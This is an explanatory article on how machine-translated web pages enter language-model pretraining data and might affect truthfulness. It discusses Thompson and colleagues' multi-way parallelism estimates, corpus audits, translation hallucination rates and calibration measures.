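# Machine-translated web text in pretraining data and its effect on the truthfulness of language models

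## How machine-translated text enters pretraining, and what truthfulness means

Machine translation (MT) is translation done by software without a human translator. Much of the web text in smaller languages is MT, often from low-quality English pages. Developers train large language models on web text, starting with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge text collection. A model therefore learns smaller languages partly from MT. Researchers have measured the amount of translated text on the web in some detail, but far fewer studies bear on whether it makes models less truthful.

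The question matters most for lower-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, however many people speak them. Most open pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but according to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), only 0.057% of the archive's pages are in an African language. When a language has so little native text (text written in it originally, not translated into it), even a modest amount of translation can make up a large part of the training data.

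### Where translated pages come from

Paid online translation began in 1988, when the Systran Centre in Paris offered it to subscribers of Minitel, a French network that predates the web, for about $1.20 a page. It became free to any internet user on December 9, 1997, when Systran and the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish. Gaspari and Hutchins (2007), in *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation*, counted more than 30 free services a decade later. Over half of the texts that people gave Babel Fish had fewer than five words, and use of that kind adds no text to the web.

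The same caution applies to the best current figure for volume. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that people translate around 1 trillion words a month with Google's tools, which cover almost 250 languages. That total includes menus, street signs and private messages, and the phrase people translate most often is "thank you". The total also doesn't show growth, since Google (2016) reported a higher figure of more than 100 billion words a day, or about 3 trillion a month. Neither post explains how the company counted.

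Website plug-ins make it easy to publish machine-translated text. The free version of GTranslate, a plug-in for the website software WordPress, translates a page for each visitor and stores nothing, so a crawler (the program that collects pages for an archive) would normally save only the original. The paid version hosts a translated copy of the whole site, with each language at its own address for search engines to index. The company lists "Increase traffic and AdSense revenue" among the paid features (AdSense is Google's advertising programme for websites). GTranslate's supported languages include Chichewa, Hmong and Sesotho, and few owners of English sites could check translations into these languages.

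Some publishers seem to translate in bulk solely for advertising revenue. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched for the web pages behind 100 short English sentences of opinion or conversation that also appeared online in many other languages. The vast majority came from articles that needed little expertise to write, such as advice on being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners. Because the English showed no signs of translation, the researchers concluded that the articles were written in English and then machine-translated into many languages. They inferred the advertising motive, and they describe the investigation as limited.

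Search engines only partly discourage publishing machine-translated pages. Google treats scraped and automatically translated pages as spam when they exist mainly to manipulate rankings and give readers little value. But its policies "do not strictly define" AI-translated content as spam, according to a company statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI*. Pages that drop out of Google's results also remain on the web, where other crawlers can collect them.

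Large platforms also translate their own content. In the 1990s, the online service CompuServe machine-translated some of its English forums into French and German, for subscribers only. Reddit began a much larger rollout in Brazil and Spain on September 25, 2024, with more than 35 countries to follow. According to PPC Land's *Reddit expands machine translation to 35 countries boosting global access* (2024), translated posts would become more visible in search results. By its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Reddit offered MT in 30 languages and credited it with much of its success in attracting new visitors outside the United States.

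### One page's journey into a corpus

Suppose the owner of an English advice site buys hosted translation, and a Swahili copy of "Six tips for new boat owners" appears at its own web address. The English page links to the copy through a language menu. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, so, as Thompson and colleagues point out, it may be more likely to find translations of pages it already has than other new pages. The crawler saves the Swahili copy in one of the archive's periodic snapshots.

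A team building a pretraining corpus then extracts the text from the snapshot, runs language identification (automatic labelling of a document's language), and removes near-duplicates and pages that fail its quality rules. The boating page may well pass all these steps. Language identification correctly labels it as Swahili, and it doesn't count as a near-duplicate of the English original because near-duplicates have almost identical wording in the same language. If its sentences are tidy enough for the quality rules, the page enters the corpus with nothing to mark it as a translation.

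Traces of a translation plug-in could reveal that a page was machine-translated. The makers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentence pairs from the web, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules against common translation plug-ins removed most of the pairs they had scraped in lower-resource languages that popular MT systems support. This was a private remark, not a published count, but it suggests that plug-ins are a major source of machine-translated text. Wording alone is a weaker clue. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area or one MT system often fail on others, particularly in lower-resource languages.

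### Scraped, commissioned and copied text

The boating page is MT that a corpus builder picks up by accident. Nobody on the training side chose the English article or the translation system, and nobody checked the result. The system may also be old, because publishers have been adding MT to the web for more than two decades with whatever software was current. Thompson and colleagues expect much of this MT to be very poor by modern standards.

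Researchers also translate good text on purpose, to make training data for languages that lack it. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues took about 155 million English documents from the part of a web corpus that a quality classifier had scored highest, and translated them into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a similar effort with educational English pages, nine languages and 1.7 trillion tokens. The translation models can be small by current standards, and much of the MultiSynt/MT corpus comes from models with roughly 75 to 230 million parameters. Researchers who commission translations can choose the source pages, know which system translated each document, and drop a system that does badly. The quality of commissioned translation therefore can't be judged from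 scraped translation, or vice versa. The same team can supply both kinds, as in *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which presents a very large collection of crawled text together with trillions of tokens of commissioned translation.

Copied or reprinted text need not be translated. When forty newspapers carry the same agency story, the story may be excellent and every copy may be in the original language. The concern is that forty copies give one report the weight of forty without adding independent evidence. Google accepts syndicated news but classes republishing other sites' content, with nothing added, as abusive scraping. Copying and translation can overlap, because a publisher can copy an article, translate it and post the result on twenty sites. Even so, a study that counts duplicates measures something different from a study that counts translations.

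### Accuracy, truthfulness and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. Which answers count as correct depends on the test. In a reading-comprehension test, for instance, the correct answer is whatever the passage supports, even if the passage is wrong.

Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's statements are true, including whether it avoids common false beliefs. These beliefs need separate attention because training a model to predict web text rewards it for reproducing popular errors. Truthfulness differs from accuracy when a model declines to answer, because "I don't know" counts against accuracy but is not a false statement. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Translation researchers use the word more narrowly, for output detached from the source text. Both senses matter here because a translation system's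 hallucination on a web page can become training text for a language model.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be a figure that the model states, such as "90% sure", or one that researchers compute from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N answers into M groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

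$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\right|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, acc_m is the share of them that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 50% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

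A model can have a perfect ECE of zero without knowing much. The model in the example is right 55% of the time, so if it had given 55% confidence on every answer, its ECE would have been zero with just as many mistakes. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence with 60% right, and 50 at 60% confidence with 90% right, its ECE is 0.30 when the two sets are grouped separately. In a single group of 100, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers grouped the answers in the same way.

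### The hypothesis and how it could hold

Thompson and colleagues observe that MT text is less fluent and less accurate than human writing, and warn that it "could produce less fluent models with more hallucinations". They analysed sentences from the web but did not train a language model on them, so they did not test this warning. They use "accuracy" to mean faithfulness to the source text, not correct answers to questions. Their warning also does not cover whether MT text makes models worse calibrated.

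Machine translation puts falsehoods into pretraining data most directly by altering facts. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news article, describes a study by the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation that translates Wikipedia articles with AI. Across 119 articles and ten language pairs, its translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections dealt with errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. A medical translator quoted in the same article had seen a serious error of this kind, in which the symbol for micro became milli, making a dose a thousand times too large. Wikipedia's editors check translations, and 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that they now block any of the association's translators who receive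 four warnings in six months over content that fails verification. An advertising page has no such editors, and its translation may come from a much older system, so its error rate is probably higher, though the Wikipedia figures cannot show by how much. Falsehoods that arise this way should differ between languages, with the English version still correct.

Poor source pages could do harm even if translated perfectly. A false health claim in English is still false when translated accurately into Swahili, and a model that learned it would repeat the error in both languages. How much harm they do depends on what the pages contain. The articles that Thompson and colleagues found were shallow but not necessarily false. Advice on deciding to be happy, for example, makes few factual claims.

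Translated text may also displace native text, since training budgets are finite. A corpus full of translated English keeps English names, places and points of reference, as Idahl and colleagues note of translated data in general. A model trained on it might know American boating rules but little about the local ones, and might guess when asked about them. Where there is hardly any native text to displace, translation could instead add true information that the language's web lacked. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, 7804j defends translating Wikipedia on largely similar grounds, arguing that the sourcing is already done and the gaps between language editions are known.

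The last way machine-translated text could make a model less truthful is through disfluency. Translationese refers to the features that mark a text as translated, such as literal phrasing and source-language word order. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that machine translations have less varied structure than human translations and a poorer vocabulary than native text. Flat or broken sentences could teach a model less per token, both about the language and about the facts the sentences carry. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) gives some support for the effect on language learning, since models pretrained on translations of more varied English did better on native text. Whether weaker language learning leads to more falsehood is still a conjecture. The effect is also hard to isolate, because a model that understands a language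 poorly will misread some questions whose answers it has learned, and a test will count those mistakes as false beliefs.

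## Measuring how much of the web is machine-translated

Publishers rarely label machine-translated text, so Thompson and colleagues used an indirect sign of it, the number of languages in which the same sentence appears. Human translators charge for each extra language, but a plug-in can translate a page into thirty languages at almost no cost, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated.

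### From sentence pairs to groups

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs in 90 languages. The pairs come from 32 Common Crawl snapshots, dated December 2017 to February 2020, which together hold 71 billion unique sentences. To find the pairs, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (*CCMatrix*, 2021) used LASER, a tool that converts each sentence into 1,024 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers in any language. They compared every sentence in one language with every sentence in another, for 1,197 of the 4,005 possible language pairs, whereas many earlier projects had searched only within pairs of pages that seemed to match.

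Two sentences count as translations of each other if they are clearly more similar than their neighbours are. The measure is a ratio called the margin:

$$M(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\frac{1}{2k}\left(\sum_{z\in NN_k(x)}\cos(x,z)+\sum_{z\in NN_k(y)}\cos(y,z)\right)}$$

Here cos(x, y) is the similarity of sentences x and y, NN_k(x) is the set of the k sentences in the other language that are closest to x, and k is 16. Schwenk and colleagues used a margin threshold of 1.06. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.90 and their average similarity to their neighbours is 0.80, the margin is about 1.13 and the pair is kept. If that average is 0.88, the margin is about 1.02 and the pair is discarded. They chose the threshold by training translation systems on the resulting pairs, so it may not give the most accurate count of translations.

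Thompson and colleagues then merged the pairs into groups of sentences with the same meaning, from the highest margin to the lowest. For example, if the best match for a sentence is between English and Spanish, that pair starts a group. A weaker match between the English sentence and a Swahili one adds the Swahili, and a match between the Spanish sentence and a French one adds the French, even if LASER never matched the English with the French. The procedure skips a pair when both of its sentences already belong to groups, so the translations of one sentence can end up in two separate groups.

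Many sentences occur in several pairs. Counting each one once leaves 7.9 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups. Thompson and colleagues then kept only one sentence per language in each group, leaving 6.4 billion sentences, because the others mostly differed in punctuation or capitalization.

### What the groups contain

Of the unique English sentences in the snapshots, 9.4% had a match in at least one other language, compared with 17.5% for French. The share across all 90 languages was about 11% (7.9 billion divided by 71 billion). These shares include originals as well as translations, because Thompson and colleagues did not try to identify which sentence in each group came first.

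Most groups contain only two languages, but larger groups contain more sentences each. A sentence's parallelism is the number of languages in its group, and a sentence is multi-way parallel if that number is three or more. The table shows how the number of sentences, the estimated translation quality and the share of one topic change as parallelism rises.

| Languages in group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of grouped sentences | Estimated quality | English sentences classed as "conversation and opinion" |
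|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model that rates a translation by comparing it with its source, without a human reference translation. Thompson and colleagues applied it to random samples of a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions. Scores fell as parallelism rose in all eight. The drop between sentences found in two languages and those found in eight or more ranged from 3.3 points for Japanese into English to 8.8 points for Chinese into English.

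Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics. Sentences that appeared in more languages were more often conversation and opinion, and less often business, news, or law and government. Law and government, for example, fell from 7.2% of sentences in two languages to 4.8% of those in eight or more. Sentences that appeared in many languages were also shorter and more predictable. Text that reaches many languages therefore doesn't represent the English web as a whole, and a language that receives much of its text this way gets more conversation and less news or law.

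Parallelism also differs between languages, averaging 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that MT makes up most of the translated text in lower-resource languages and a large fraction of all web text in them.

### What the 57.1% figure refers to

The best-known number from the study is that 57.1% of sentences are multi-way parallel. This is a share of the 6.4 billion sentences that have a match in another language, and it excludes the other 64 billion or so sentences in the snapshots. The number is often misread as a share of the whole web. In an online discussion headed *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*, one commenter took it to mean that "57% of ALL sentences on the Internet appeared to be machine translated".

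Multi-way parallel sentences make up roughly 5 or 6% of all 71 billion sentences, depending on how one treats near-duplicates. Some of these are originals rather than translations. If each of the 2.2 billion groups contains its own original, at most 5.7 billion of the 7.9 billion matched sentences are translations, whether human or machine. That is about 8% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the matching must have missed some translations.

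However, a worldwide share of 8% is an average over 90 languages, and the share could be much larger in the languages of most concern, such as Swahili. English and a few other large languages supply most of the 71 billion sentences (English alone has 14.3 billion), and English is probably more often the source of a translation than the result.

### From multi-way parallel to machine-translated

The main evidence that multi-way parallel text comes from MT is the fall in quality, which is consistent across languages. But MT is not the only possible cause. CometQE gives low scores both to bad translations and to sentences that LASER matched by mistake. Such mismatches may be more common in large groups, which grow through chains of matches. If the Spanish sentence differs slightly from the English and the French differs slightly from the Spanish, the French may differ more from the English,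 even if people wrote all three.

Some sentences could also be matched by coincidence. Highly parallel sentences are short, often five to ten words in the sample that Thompson and colleagues inspected, and people in many countries can independently write something like "I don't know what to do". Because Schwenk and colleagues compared whole collections and not just matching pages, such sentences can be paired even if neither is a translation of the other. The margin reduces this risk somewhat, since a stock phrase tends to have many close neighbours. Thompson and colleagues traced most of their sample to whole English articles, but finding an article doesn't prove that the matching Swahili sentence comes from a translation of that article.

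With whole documents, researchers could tell that a Swahili page is a translation when ten consecutive sentences of an article all have matches on it. Thompson and colleagues noted that no suitable collection was publicly available when they did their work. *DocHPLT* (2025) has since supplied one, with translated documents in dozens of languages, including Swahili.

Thompson and colleagues found in experiments that LASER tends to score machine translations higher than human ones. They cite these experiments and the quality scores as strong evidence that highly parallel text is MT. The same tendency makes ccMatrix a biased sample. If human translations are more likely to fall below the threshold, MT will make up a larger share of the matches than of the translations on the web.

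Some human translation is also highly parallel. International organisations publish in several languages, and translators have put the Bible into far more. In Thompson and colleagues' English sample, religious text made up 3.4% of sentences available in two languages and 5.4% of those available in eight or more, so it cannot explain much of the pattern in that sample. Religious text matters more in some smaller languages. According to *HPLT 3.0*, biblical sites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 of its language collections, many of them African, and practically all of the documents in Bemba, a language of Zambia. A filter that removed all highly parallel text as MT could discard most of the human-written text in such a language.

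Translation plug-ins leave traces on a page that don't depend on the quality of the text or on the number of languages. The ParaCrawl team says plug-in rules removed most of its pairs in supported lower-resource languages, which independently supports Thompson and colleagues' reading. ParaCrawl deliberately targets sites rich in translations, though, so this finding can't be generalized to the whole web. Anyone with access to the raw pages could use the project's public, annotated list of MT filters to count how many carry such traces.

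Most sentences found in eight or more languages are probably machine-translated. The evidence is strongest for major languages. Thompson and colleagues scored eight translation directions, all among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, because CometQE was trained on human ratings of such pairs and should be most accurate on them. For Swahili or Sesotho, the conclusion depends on assuming that the same pattern holds, and on the remark about plug-ins.

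### From translated sentences to a share of the web

The claim about "a large fraction" of the web in lower-resource languages depends on the total number of sentences in each language, but Schwenk and colleagues published totals only for the 54 largest. For the other 36, Thompson and colleagues could count only the sentences with a match. Counting the rest would have meant reprocessing the snapshots, which they judged too expensive.

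The ten languages with an average parallelism of 8.6 are all among those 36, but average parallelism can't be used to estimate the missing share. Suppose two languages have 10 million sentences each, with matches for 1 million sentences in one and 6 million in the other. If the matched sentences in both belong to groups of 8.6 languages on average, the two languages have the same average parallelism, but the matched share is 10% in one and 60% in the other. The high figure shows that text in a small language usually has many translations if it has any, but not how much of the language's text has any translations.

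High parallelism in small languages doesn't necessarily indicate machine translation. A publisher who pays for a Sesotho version has usually already paid for French and Spanish, so text in small languages would tend to have translations in many other languages even if people had done all the work. The claim that a large fraction of the text in small languages is machine-translated therefore depends on the smaller languages among the 54 with known totals, where many sentences have matches, and on an extrapolation from them to the rest.

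Estimates based on Common Crawl also may not hold for the whole web. Common Crawl's crawler follows links from pages to their translations, so the archive may hold a larger share of translations than the web does. The archive's own statistics don't correct for this, and *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that they describe each crawl as released, without modelling what it samples. Any such bias hardly matters for pretraining, because developers train on Common Crawl and its derivatives, with whatever mixture the crawler collected.

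Other features of the method also lower the count. Schwenk and colleagues searched fewer than a third of the possible language pairs, although merging through shared languages recovers some of the missing links. A machine-translated page has no match if the crawler never saved the original. LASER may also fail to match translations so poor that their meaning has changed, which are the ones most likely to introduce falsehoods into a model.

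Thompson and colleagues counted sentences, but a model learns from tokens. Highly parallel sentences are shorter than average, so they make up a smaller share of tokens than of sentences. The researchers also counted each distinct sentence only once, while a pretraining corpus may contain it many times. Their percentages are thus a rough guide to the amount of MT in a particular training set before filtering.

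### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Thompson and colleagues published in 2024, but the newest page in their data dates from February 2020, before language models were commonly used for translation and more than four years before Reddit began its large rollout of translated posts.

A newer count could use software that detects machine translation from its wording, but such software is unreliable. In tests reported in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, leading language models from 2025 detected fewer than half of the machine-translated passages in Swahili and about a third or fewer in Afrikaans, so a count that relied on them could be far from the true figure.

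*HPLT 3.0* contains newer translated text from the web, with 1.1 billion sentence pairs after filtering. Each pair matches English with one of 28 European languages. Researchers could merge the pairs through their shared English sentences, much as Thompson and colleagues did, to see whether parallelism has risen since 2020. The result would still exclude Swahili and every other African language. The human checks in *HPLT 3.0* don't count MT separately, because readers marked obvious translations as "unnatural" along with keyword lists and boilerplate.

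Counts of multilingual websites are more recent, and they suggest growth. According to OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, 10.99% of sites on the national domains of European Union countries were multilingual in 2019 and 17.00% in 2025. Different research teams produced the two figures from different data, so part of the rise may reflect a change of method. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, updated in April 2026, puts the share for the whole web at 15%, with an average of five languages per multilingual site. Among the million most visited sites, 33.7% are multilingual, with an average of seven languages.

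These averages imply 1.6 language versions for every website. If each site has one original version, the other 0.6 make up more than a third of all versions. The share of pages or words that come from translation could be higher or lower, because a version may be a single page or a complete copy, and a company may write separate text for each market. The counts also include human translation. Still, they show that multilingual sites are common enough to supply a great deal of translated text.

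In the largest recent measurement of Common Crawl, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-generated text in 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. If the study were mainly detecting translations from English, one would expect the share to be higher for pages with no English.

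A page translated by a language model would fit the definition Visokay and colleagues use, but they do not separate translation from other uses of AI. Older MT is almost certainly missing from their estimate. They treated every flagged page in pre-2022 snapshots as a false alarm and corrected the later figures accordingly, so any detections caused by older MT would be subtracted. A commercial detector also flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from those years. Some of these pages come from the same period as ccMatrix, when the web already held plenty of MT, which suggests that detectors of AI text rarely flag it.

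The estimate for non-English pages is also less certain. The main detector found only 36.3% of the AI-generated text in a multilingual test set, and the researchers used that one rate to correct for missed pages in all languages other than English. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that are in none of their test sets. The 17.0% is therefore an average over many languages and can't be read as an estimate for any one of them.

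The same sample offers a weak check on how the mix of languages has changed. Between 2019 and 2026, pages with no English rose only from 35.8% to 37.3% of the total, and pages combining English with another language rose from 23.9% to 25.0%. These shares would probably have changed more if enough translated pages had been added to transform the archive's overall balance of languages. However, even a tenfold increase in pages in a small language such as Sesotho would be invisible in these totals. Translations could also have replaced native pages without changing the proportions.

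Researchers have measured AI text and multilingual websites again since language models came into wide use, but none of the later studies repeats Thompson and colleagues' count on newer web snapshots or fills in the totals for the 36 smallest languages. The amount of machine-translated text in those languages could have changed considerably, particularly in those that free translation services have only recently added.

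A repeat of the count would also be harder to interpret. In the older snapshots, the low quality of sentences that appeared in many languages helped to show that software had translated them. As MT improves, the quality gap between machine and human translation should shrink, and high parallelism will be a weaker sign of poor text. A new count would need to combine parallelism with the traces that translation plug-ins leave on a page. It would also need to report quality separately, because good and bad machine translations could affect a model's truthfulness very differently.

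## Translation errors and other faults that readers find in multilingual corpora

Counting matched sentences shows little about how the text reads in each language, so several teams have had people read random samples from multilingual corpora. Most of the faults they found are unrelated to translation, such as text in the wrong language, lists of links and leftover menus. The audits provide much less information about machine translation, mainly because few of the auditors were looking for it.

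### What the auditors looked for

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had 51 volunteers read samples from 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair in one of five well-known datasets. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary web text for training language models, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentence pairs for training translation systems. The volunteers labelled up to 100 random lines per corpus as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. For sentence pairs, they could also mark the translation as wrong.

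Fifteen of the corpora had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were correct. Most of the bad corpora held sentence pairs, but 20 held ordinary text. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Such problems are easy to overlook in a large dataset. The share of correct lines in mC4 was 72% when every audited language counted equally, but 93% when languages were weighted by size, because the eight largest languages supply over 63% of the sentences and have almost no faults.

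Volunteers in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues would usually have marked a clumsy machine translation as correct. The researchers wanted to estimate an upper limit on quality, so they encouraged volunteers to forgive translation mistakes as long as the overall meaning came through. They had no label for text that was in the right language but unnatural, and afterwards recommended adding one. They also described the lack of analysis of how much text was machine-generated, including by machine translation, as an important gap in their work.

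Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, covered many more languages in less depth. Two of the researchers divided 498 languages between them, most of which they could not speak, and looked at 20 documents in each. They checked whether the text was plausibly in the right language. For languages they didn't know, they searched the web for a few of the sentences to see what kind of site used them. They dropped 79 languages. Their summary of problems covers religious text, short documents, noise, boilerplate and pornography, but has no category for machine translation.

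People can do this kind of audit without knowing the language. Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat part of the CCAligned audit, and the non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. But someone who can't read Sesotho can't tell whether a Sesotho page sounds like a translation.

The audit in *HPLT 3.0* comes closest to covering machine translation. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents per language, 348 on average. They marked a document as "unnatural" if it was a list of search keywords, mostly boilerplate, or "very obvious" machine translation. They separately marked documents that contained artifacts such as menus or cut-off text. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the languages.

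| Language | Unnatural text | Text with artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24–30% | 4–7% |
| Japanese | 13–23% | 47–61% |
| French | 10–21% | 13–23% |
| Serbian | 6–27% | 48–75% |
| Spanish | 5–10% | 15–23% |
| Hindi | 1–6% | 20–33% |
| English | 0–5% | 29–43% |
| Yoruba | 0–5% | 7–16% |
| Catalan | 0–1% | 0–3% |

These intervals account for sampling error but not for differences between annotators, which can be much larger. One Czech annotator marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%. Both figures fall outside the published interval of 24–30%, so the Czech estimate depends heavily on how many documents each person read. The table therefore can't be used to rank languages, and Czech probably doesn't have many times more unnatural text than Catalan.

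The low figure for Yoruba is weak evidence against Thompson and colleagues' expectation that MT would make up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages. Yoruba is the only African language in the audit, and one would get its interval of 0–5% from, for example, finding no unnatural text in about 70 documents. The readers also saw only text that had survived filtering, and they could have accepted any translation that was not obviously bad.

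### Why readers catch bad MT and miss fluent MT

Someone who reads a corpus in one language sees the translation without its source. They can still notice scrambled word order, an idiom translated word for word, or a phrase repeated five times, but they can't detect other faults from the text alone. Suppose an English page warns parents not to give aspirin to young children, and the Swahili version leaves out the "not". The Swahili sentence is still grammatical, so a reader would have to know some medicine or find the English page to notice the error.

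Readers of a single-language corpus can judge fluency much better than accuracy, and rating scales for corpora reflect this. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) hired two professional linguists for each of 11 European languages to grade paragraphs on a five-point scale. The top grade was for "publishable" text, defined as running text that has no mistakes and might appear in a blog post or news article, and a fluent mistranslation would meet that definition.

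Readers often disagree even about fluency. The two linguists chose the same grade for 48% of paragraphs in Montenegrin and 87% in Bosnian, with the other languages in between. They disagreed most often about whether a paragraph was publishable or slightly non-standard, and decent but stiff machine translation would probably fall in that same range.

Newer machine translation systems produce more fluent text, so people who read only the output will miss a larger share of the errors. A future audit might find less unnatural text than *HPLT 3.0* did even if the amount of machine-translated text had grown.

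### Errors that change facts

A translation can make a true statement false by changing a name, number or unit, dropping a negation, or adding something that isn't in the source. In the earlier example, a changed unit made a dose a thousand times too large.

Kreutzer and colleagues found many changed names and numbers in sentence pairs that were supposed to be translations. One pair matched an English sentence about UK prime minister Boris Johnson with a Dutch sentence about Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte. Another matched 24 March 2018 with 14 November 2018. Software had paired these sentences because they look alike, so the errors come from bad matching, not machine translation. Each sentence about a prime minister was true when written, and a language model trained on it alone would have learned nothing false. But a translation system trained on the pair is taught to translate one name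 as the other. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that such data may encourage systems to invent facts.

Many of the sentence pairs used to train translation systems were wrong translations. Averaged across the audited languages, these made up 68% of pairs in WikiMatrix and 29% in CCAligned. Systems trained on such mismatched pairs can reproduce the errors in fluent text when they are used to translate websites.

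Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, measured how often translation systems produce hallucinations, meaning text detached from the source. They tested M2M-100, a family of models trained on 7.5 billion web sentences in 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small model derived from the largest of them. The models translated Wikipedia sentences in 64 directions, to and from English for 32 other languages. One detector flagged translations that depended very little on the source sentence, and another flagged translations that repeated the same phrase. The table shows the average share of sentences with a hallucination. For lower-resource languages, it also gives the share for the median direction in brackets.

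| Model | 16 low-resource directions | 38 medium-resource directions | 10 high-resource directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages for low-resource languages are far above the medians because the systems fail badly in some languages and do acceptably in others. With the largest M2M-100 model, half of the 16 translation directions had hallucination rates of about 2.2% or less, so given the overall average, the other half must have averaged at least 20%. The medium-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu, two pairs for which it had seen little or no paired text in training. In a separate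 test on news, the smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 48% of sentences in the two low-resource directions, which were apparently between English and Hausa.

Even a moderate rate of hallucinated sentences can affect many pages. If 2.2% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors are independent, a page of 20 sentences has a 36% chance of containing at least one. At a rate of 20%, nearly every page would contain one.

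The hallucination rate also varied with the direction of translation. The medium-sized model hallucinated in 4.1% of sentences when translating out of English and 2.3% when translating into it. Web publishers who translate English articles for advertising revenue are translating out of English, the direction with the higher rate.

A hallucinated translation that repeats one phrase over and over is easy to remove from a corpus, because readers and simple filters can catch it. Fluent text with no connection to the source is harder to catch, and Guerreiro and colleagues found that it made up a larger share of hallucinations in low-resource languages than in others. Low-resource languages also have more hallucinations overall.

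Some of the hallucinated text came from the training data. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic language, and the models produced the same toxic phrases for unrelated source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact copies of toxic hallucinations among the reference translations in the web data used to build the models' training set. This is direct evidence that a translation system can reproduce faults from a web corpus in new text, though the researchers did not check whether anyone had published that text.

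SMaLL100 hallucinated much less in low-resource languages than the larger models, though its translations were not necessarily better overall. Its developers sampled all language pairs equally during training, and its design makes it rely more on the source sentence. For researchers who commission translated training data, often with small models, parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much invented text they will get.

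These rates leave out most errors in names, numbers and negation. A translation that drops a "not" still depends heavily on the source sentence and repeats nothing, so neither detector would normally flag it. Fact-changing errors must therefore be more common than hallucinations, and they could be many times more common in languages where hallucinations are rare.

### What newer systems have changed

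Language models now do much of the translation that older systems used to do. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, had ALMA-7B-R, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained further for translation, translate half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. The model hallucinated in 0.01% of its German translations, 0.04% for both Czech and Russian, 0.08% for Icelandic and 0.46% for Chinese. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucination more likely.

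Tang and colleagues detected hallucinations with software that scores how similar a translation is in meaning to its source. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones. Guerreiro and colleagues used different detectors, so the two sets of hallucination rates aren't directly comparable. The model also had extensive training in all five languages, so its low rates can't be expected in Hausa or Zulu.

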